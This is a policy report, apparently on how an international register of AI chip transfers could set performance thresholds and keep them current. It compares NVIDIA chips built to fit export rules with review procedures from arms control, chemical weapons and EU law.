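The A800 and H800 were the first clear examples of AI chips built to fit an export rule. After the 2023 rule, NVIDIA developed three more chips mainly for export, each just short of a different limit. The L2's TPP is about 1,544, below the minimum of 1,600. The L20's TPP of about 1,912 is above that minimum, but its density of roughly 3.1 is below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 is dense enough that the lighter control would apply at a TPP of 2,400, but its TPP is 2,368, or 1.3 percent less.

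NVIDIA did the same with gaming cards. It sold a version of the RTX 4090 in China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Chips like these can still be very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and adapted its software to make up for the slower links. NVIDIA had designed the H800 to stay within the limit the government set, so the companies were not evading the rules in the legal sense.

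A manufacturer can also change a chip's performance considerably without designing a new processor. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its computing capacity disabled. That lowers its TPP, and it also lowers its density because the area stays the same.

A reporting threshold would create a weaker incentive, although some buyers might still prefer chips that their governments did not have to declare.

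### The measure stops tracking usefulness

A threshold can also fail when its number is still reasonable but its measure no longer reflects what buyers want. MTOPS gave too much weight to arithmetic on short numbers. Its replacement does not count such arithmetic, which most AI models now use.

The B300 shows how large the resulting error can be. It performs only about 1.25 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so its adjusted peak performance is roughly 0.4 weighted teraflops (1.25 × 0.3), below even the 2006 threshold of 0.75. The older H100 scores about 20 because NVIDIA used more of that chip for 64-bit arithmetic. By this measure, the performance of NVIDIA's best chip fell about fiftyfold between 2022 and 2025, while its TPP more than tripled.

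TPP handles short numbers better. NVIDIA has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, but that compares 16-bit arithmetic on one chip with 4-bit arithmetic on another and counts the gains from skipping zeros. TPP rose roughly 130-fold, from about 304 for the first chip to 40,000 for the second. The correction is imperfect. The B300 has a TPP of 56,000 with 4-bit numbers but only 36,000 with 8-bit ones, and a user whose model needs 8-bit numbers gets no benefit from the higher figure.

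TPP also excludes memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished AI model. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. It is therefore a poor substitute for the H100 in training a model but a good one for some kinds of everyday use. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit computing speed grew faster than memory bandwidth, with the ratio between them rising by about 32 percent a year. The January 2026 rule accounted for memory by setting limits for bandwidth as well as TPP.

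The oldest of these problems is that users can link computers together. In 1999 a congressional committee reported that Chinese users were connecting less powerful American computers to get more computing power. A Pentagon advisory board warned the same year that clusters weakened controls on supercomputers, even if governments could still control the largest single machines. In 2001 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that no measure could adequately describe the performance of such systems and proposed abandoning the thresholds.

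Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none, and that everyone in the industry knew how to use it. They had a point, because the proposed alternatives also had problems. For example, GAO considered counting processors instead, but found that researchers and companies did not agree on what a processor was.

The 2025 framework treated linked chips differently, by adding up the TPP of all the chips a country imported. A hundred chips of 2,000 TPP and ten of 20,000 would both have used 200,000 of the country's allocation. This total would have given officials a better measure of computing power than a list of chip models, although it ignored how well the chips were connected. The framework was withdrawn before anyone could see how it worked in practice.

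### Up for computers, down for weapons

Wassenaar has raised its thresholds for computers, while the Register has only lowered its own. Old computers keep working, as old mortars do, but computers at the old thresholds became so common that licensing them was burdensome and achieved little.

Unlike the UN expert groups, Wassenaar's members are also willing to delete entries. In 2021 they removed technical data on four manufacturing processes that had been on the list since 1996, because companies by then used the processes for products such as golf clubs and cars.

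Thresholds for AI chips have not followed this upward pattern as closely. The 2023 rule lowered the minimum TPP from 4,800 to 1,600 for the densest chips, and the 4,800 threshold did not change as chips improved. This was partly deliberate, because the United States wanted to hold China at a roughly fixed level while US companies moved ahead. Wassenaar, by contrast, raised its thresholds to keep up with the market. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the fastest NVIDIA chip then exportable to China. After the H200 decision, the ratio fell to 3.54.

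Governments that set up a chip register would therefore have to decide what its threshold was for. Raising it to follow the most powerful chips would remove older chips from the register, even though they worked as well as before. An H100 will perform 989 trillion operations per second for as long as it lasts, so a country that collects 50,000 of them second-hand will have the same computing power as one that bought them new.

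## What review procedure could keep AI chip categories current?

If the performance of the leading chip doubles every d years and a threshold stays fixed for L years, performance grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. Based on the Register's calendar, a realistic value for L is about three and a half years. The General Assembly acted on the last expert report in December 2025 and should act on the next one in late 2028, and governments would first use any new description in the returns due in May 2029.

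The doubling time, d, is 1.43 years at the NVIDIA trend of 62 percent growth a year and about 2.25 years at Epoch AI's slower figure of 36 percent.

| How long the threshold stands | Doubling every 1.43 years | Doubling every 2.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (annual revision with immediate effect) | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 3.5 years (experts agree on a change in 2028) | 5.5 times | 2.9 times |
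| 6.5 years (they fail in 2028 and agree in 2031) | 23 times | 7.4 times |

A gap of 3.5 years is bad but perhaps bearable. If governments had set a threshold in December 2025 at the speed of the best chip on sale, by May 2029 it would also cover chips only a fifth to a third as fast as the best one then on sale. One failed review would lengthen the gap to 6.5 years, which is much worse. Failure is also the usual result, since seven of the Register's eleven expert groups changed no category description.

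These figures slightly understate the problem because the experts agree on their text months before the Assembly votes. Measured from the last group's final session in May 2025, L is four years and the factors are about 7 and 3.4.

A chip register would therefore need a procedure that is quicker and that one government can't easily stop. Several are already in use elsewhere.

| Procedure | Precedent | Who decides | Speed |
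|---|---|---|---|
| Technical annex | Chemical weapons lists | All members, by not objecting; otherwise their annual conference | About a year, or 600 days in 2018–2020 |
| Annual review | Wassenaar export control lists | 42 governments by consensus | Every year, plus the time to change national law |
| Delegated power | Computing threshold in the EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | At any time, plus three to six months for objections |
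| List of models | 1990 treaty on forces in Europe | All members by consensus | Periodic |
| Formula | US thresholds for reporting mergers | Nobody, once the formula is law | Every year |
| Expiry date | EU sanctions on Russia | All EU governments | Every six months |
| Voluntary tier | Small arms in the Register | UN experts by consensus, then each government for itself | Immediate once agreed, but reviews are three years apart |

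### A technical annex

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow procedure for amending its main text and a faster one for changing its lists of chemicals. Under Article XV, an amendment to the main text needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the members ask for it. One vote against defeats the amendment, and if it passes, every government that voted for it must ratify it.

A change to the lists needs no ratification. The Executive Council of the OPCW, the organisation that runs the treaty, has 90 days from receiving a proposal to recommend for or against it. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified of the approval, so an uncontroversial change takes about a year.

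The United States, Canada and the Netherlands tried this route after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury, England, with a nerve agent that was not on the lists. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), they submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018, and the Council backed it 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Then one member objected, so the proposal had to wait for the conference of all members that November.

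The objector was probably Russia. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Moscow first opposed the change and relented after proposing additions of its own. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the new text took effect, which was 600 days after the first proposal. The leading AI chip would improve by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 in that time.

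The objection delayed the proposal by about eight months but could not block it on its own, because the conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. This is the biggest difference from the Register, where Egypt's refusal in 1997 delayed the artillery threshold for six years. The bargaining was similar in both cases, but in 2019 it led to two additions.

A fast procedure may still be used rarely. These were the first chemicals that members had added since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to Chemistry World, and they did so only in response to a poisoning. A chip register could address this by requiring its secretariat to propose a threshold every year, even if it recommends no change.

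The chemical lists identify which chemicals the treaty's verification rules apply to, but they don't define a chemical weapon, so a poison missing from the lists is still illegal as a weapon. A chip register could similarly describe AI accelerators in general terms in its main text and put the threshold in an annex. If the annex went out of date, a government that wanted to be open would still know what kind of chip other governments cared about.

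Governments might disagree about whether a change to a computing threshold can take the shorter route, which is for "matters of an administrative or technical nature". A threshold looks technical, but it also determines whose purchases become public, and a government could reasonably call that political.

### Annual review by consensus

At their annual meeting in December 2025, Wassenaar's members updated the entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems that they no longer considered militarily significant.

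More contentious items have been harder to add to the lists since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a Russian veto kept several additions off the lists, and a growing number of states and the EU have adopted controls on such items without waiting for agreement. In January 2024, American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or working around it, an idea that WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still a member at the end of 2025.

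The EU's latest list includes changes that the whole group agreed in 2025 and further commitments that EU governments had accepted, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The additions include some advanced computing chips.

Annual meetings can remove outdated items from a list even when the members are on very bad terms, but they can't make members agree on a disputed addition. For a chip register, raising a threshold would resemble a deletion and might well be approved. Lowering it, or adding a test for memory speed, would be an addition, and one government could block it every year.

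Wassenaar's members can act alone because each applies the lists through its own laws. Members of a chip register could also act alone by reporting more than the agreed text required. But an exporter and an importer using different lists would often disagree about whether a shipment should be reported, and mismatches between exporters' and importers' reports are already common in the Register.

Annual decisions also take time to reach national law. Wassenaar's 2021 threshold increase took 15 months to apply in the United States. If a threshold takes that long and then stands for a year, it is 2.25 years old when its replacement takes effect, and by then the leading chip has outgrown it by a factor of two to three. Governments could avoid much of this delay in a reporting system if their national rules referred to the current annex.

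### Delegating the number

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer then has extra duties. This threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than the speed of a chip, but it also tends to go out of date. The Commission, the EU's executive, can change it through a delegated act, a rule adopted under powers that the law grants. The European Parliament or the member governments can block the rule within three months, or six if they extend the deadline.

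The Commission doesn't have to use this power on any schedule. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the threshold static and notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. According to Ansari, the computing used to train the most advanced models doubles about every six months. At that rate, it grew tenfold between August 2024, when the Act took effect, and April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out. Other researchers have recommended raising the threshold by the same factor, to 10^26, and reviewing it periodically.

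Delegation is also easier in the EU than it would be at the UN. The Commission answers to an elected parliament, has a large technical staff and enforces the law whose threshold it can change. Governments that didn't trust each other might hesitate to let a small office like the Register's set a threshold, particularly if they suspected one country had influence over the office.

### Naming the models

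The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, from which the Register took much of its wording, combined general definitions with a list of models. Its list of tanks, for example, included the American M-1 and the Soviet T-72. It also listed "look-alikes", vehicles that resembled armoured personnel carriers but did not count as such. The members could update the list in a consultative group, and the treaty specified that these updates were not amendments, so they did not need to be ratified.

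A list of model names would suit chips rather well, because almost anyone can look for "H100" on an invoice, while calculating a chip's total processing performance (TPP) requires knowing its speed at several number lengths. The list needn't be very long. The NVIDIA study covers 102 data-centre models over about 18 years, or between five and six a year, although other makers would add to that. Governments could also put gaming cards on a look-alike list instead of setting a threshold high enough to exclude them.

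A list would also ease the problem of old chips. If governments raised the threshold to keep up with new products, they could still list an older model by name as long as many people used it.

A register that relied only on model names would miss each new chip until somebody added it, as it would have missed NVIDIA's A800 and H800. The European treaty's general definitions applied alongside its list. A chip register would need the same arrangement, so that an unlisted chip above the threshold counted from its first sale. The treaty's consultative group also worked by consensus, which would leave the status of a disputed model unresolved.

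### Tying the threshold to the leading chip

A formula can update a reporting threshold without a new decision each time. US merger law already uses one. Companies must notify the government before completing a large merger, and officials adjust the minimum size every year in line with national output. That minimum rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025 without another vote in Congress.

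Suppose a chip register covered every chip with at least 10 percent of the leading chip's TPP. With NVIDIA's B300 in the lead at 56,000, the threshold would be 5,600. The register would cover the H100 (15,824) but not the RTX 4090 gaming card (5,280).

But manufacturers could move this threshold without building a much more useful chip. The B300's TPP is 56,000 with 4-bit numbers but only 36,000 with 8-bit numbers. If it had no fast 4-bit mode, the threshold would be 3,600, and the RTX 4090 and the older A100 (TPP 4,992) would both count. Adding the 4-bit mode raises the threshold to 5,600, which takes both chips out of the register even though neither has become slower.

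Governments would also have to agree on which product is the leading chip. Cerebras sells a processor made from an entire silicon wafer, and if it counted as one chip, the threshold could rise above almost everything else on the market. An average of several widely sold chips would be harder to distort than a single chip's figure, and a cap on how far the threshold could move in a year would limit the effect of a mistake. Each safeguard makes the formula harder to explain, and members would have to negotiate all of them before the formula saved any time.

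The formula would also drop older chips automatically. The H100 would fall below 10 percent of the leading chip's TPP once that figure passed about 158,000. At the two growth rates, this would happen between 2.1 and 3.4 years after the B300. Dropping the H100 then may be acceptable if owners have retired most of theirs. If they have sold them instead, a government could import thousands without having to report them.

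### Expiry dates and trial tiers

An expiry date forces governments to look at a rule again. The EU's broad economic sanctions on Russia, for example, have lasted six months at a time. All member governments must agree to each renewal, which gives any of them a regular chance to bargain. In January 2025 Hungary held up a renewal until it received assurances about its energy supply.

The most important part of the procedure is what happens if governments don't agree on a new threshold. If the reporting request lapsed along with the old threshold, a government that disliked reporting would only have to wait. If the old threshold stayed in force, as it does in the Register, the deadline would put little pressure on governments to agree. A third option is to set the threshold by formula until they agree on a new one. Governments would only need to find the formula tolerable for a year or two,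 and its flaws would give them a reason to negotiate.

For a new kind of product, governments could start with a voluntary tier, as they did for small arms in 2016. This might suit chips that only run finished models, if some governments wanted them in the register and others did not. The first reports would show how many such chips countries were trading. Governments could also define success in advance, which they did not do in the small arms trial. For example, they could agree that the new type would join the main list after two years if 30 governments had reported it, unless a majority voted against. Opponents might refuse to start a trial on those terms, but supporters would learn that before working on it for years.

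### What proposals for AI agreements say

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out an unusually detailed review procedure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Their draft agreement would be far stricter than a voluntary register. Its members, led by the United States and China, would ban large training runs and put most AI chips under inspection.

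The draft does include a register. Each government would declare every group of connected chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, and update the information at least every 90 days. Computing capacity is measured in "H100-equivalents".

A technical body would propose changes to the definitions. An Executive Council would oversee it, at first with only the United States and China as members, and either could veto a change. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could change the size of a reportable group immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This reverses the Register's order, because the new number would apply before governments consented to it. The procedure would be very quick, but since either country could block approval, a threshold could change and then revert after a month.

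The other members would have much less say. They could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them, and it could change the agreement for everybody by its own consensus. Restricting the veto to two governments should make decisions easier, as long as those two are willing to talk to each other. The UN's other members seem very unlikely to accept this arrangement for a register that asked them all to report.

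The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, the same interval as the Register's reviews. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too long for AI, and suggest borrowing the Chemical Weapons Convention's distinction between amendments and technical changes.

A limit measured in H100s still becomes outdated as chips improve. By TPP, one B300 equals about 3.5 H100s, so five B300s already exceed the limit of 16 H100s. If the leading chip keeps improving at the faster of the two rates, a single chip will exceed the limit around 2028, and at the slower rate around 2030. Chips might improve more slowly under an agreement that also limited their production. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, but that reason would weaken as the price per unit of computing fell.

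Yet they also say that the limit might have to come down, perhaps to eight. Better algorithms let people train more capable models on the same hardware, so a group that wants to prevent dangerous training has reason to lower its limits even as chips improve. A government that mainly wants to keep paperwork manageable would raise them. The members of a register would have to choose between these goals before delegating the number to anyone, because a technical body can't make that choice on technical grounds.

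In *Part III* of a series on security devices built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that an international body define which chips are relevant to AI. They expect its members to monitor the thresholds and renegotiate them continuously, arriving at "some form of consensus". They reason that outvoting a country that can make its own chips would achieve little, because that country could ignore a definition it had not accepted.

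They also suggest a fairly low threshold for registering data-centre chips, since a registry costs little to run and makes it much easier to extend oversight later if some chips turn out to be more dangerous than expected. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. A low threshold would also make the review procedure less critical, because new data-centre chips would all be well above it. However, the registry would include more chips of little importance, and their number would grow each year that nobody raised the threshold.

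*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours an expert panel that meets regularly, and cites the Commission's delegated power as a model for acting quickly. It suggests that the panel adjust limits on training when tests show that a model has reached a given level of performance with less computing than earlier models needed. This approach would be harder to apply to chips, because the same chip can train many different models. The paper also warns that today's tests are imprecise, so the limits would need a wide safety margin.

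### Consent, comparable data and chip makers

Faster procedures generally give each government less control. This is a drawback because consensus protects governments from having others redefine what they agreed to report. That protection matters less in a voluntary register, unless someone later uses the same threshold in an embargo. Governments could reduce that risk by requiring any other agreement that borrows the threshold to name a specific version, much as the Arms Trade Treaty refers to the register's descriptions as of a fixed date.

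A chip register could also require more than one objection to stop a change, say from five governments or a tenth of the members. Under the chemical treaty, a single objection sends a proposal to the full conference. A major chip producer would probably want a veto anyway, and Aarne and Petrie's point about self-sufficient countries suggests it might get one in practice.

Annual changes would also make the figures harder to compare over time. Reporting by model mostly solves this. Governments that won't name models could report one year's total under both the old and new thresholds, much as economists link price indexes when the basket of goods changes. Because this adds work in the years when officials are already learning a new definition, it would be sensible to make small corrections less often and use double reporting only for larger ones.

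Another difficulty is that the people who know most about chips work for the companies that sell them. Reviewers can calculate the TPP of most current models from published specifications, but manufacturers also know what they will release next year and how easily they could change it. A review that excluded manufacturers might set a threshold just below a product that was about to become common. But if manufacturers helped set the threshold, they would know in advance what number to design their next product around.

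The US Commerce Department takes advice on export controls from committees that include industry representatives, so governments have some experience with this conflict of interest. A chip register could ask manufacturers to submit specifications for every new model and let them give evidence, but not vote or attend the final meeting. Independent laboratories could test a sample of chips against the submitted figures.

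Even at short notice, a manufacturer could get below a threshold by disabling part of an existing processor, as NVIDIA did for the H20. The general description should therefore let reviewers add a chip that falls just below the threshold if buyers use it for the same purpose as chips above it.

### Where chips differ from weapons

Many countries make artillery, but only a few companies design and make most AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced ones. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. The people running a register could therefore learn a lot from a handful of sales records, without waiting for some 190 governments to file returns.

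But much of this production is in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and could not report to a register like the current one. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a possible model, since Taiwan accepts them under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for chips.

Most buyers of AI chips are companies. A defence ministry knows how many tanks it has bought, but a government may have to ask private firms how many chips they have imported, and the firms may consider the answer a trade secret. Governments would need legal powers to collect the figures, and perhaps permission to publish only national totals. Aarne and Petrie observe that a relatively small number of multinational companies own most data-centre chips and already keep export control records, so the problem may be manageable.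 But when an American company buys American-designed chips for a data centre in Texas, the purchase may not count as an international transfer. A chip register that left out domestic purchases, as the UN Register's main categories do, could miss many of the largest purchases.

Unlike a tank, which can fight alone, an AI chip is of little use for training an advanced model unless it works with many others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and they expect anyone evading an agreement to spread the work out like this. Governments would therefore have to keep two numbers current, one for the individual chip and one for the size of a group. Better links between distant data centres could make the second number outdated even if chips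 stopped getting faster.

Chips, unlike warships, can also be useful to someone who never takes possession of them, because a company can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre abroad. The United States has recently had to adapt its export controls to this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on 19 November, restricts exports of chips to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power remotely to companies based in China and certain other countries. It requires exporters and data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns them.

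A register of transfers would record rented chips in the country where they were installed. If a Malaysian data centre imported 10,000 chips and rented them to a company in another country, Malaysia's report would correctly list all 10,000. The other country's government would have no imports to declare, even if members had just revised the threshold.
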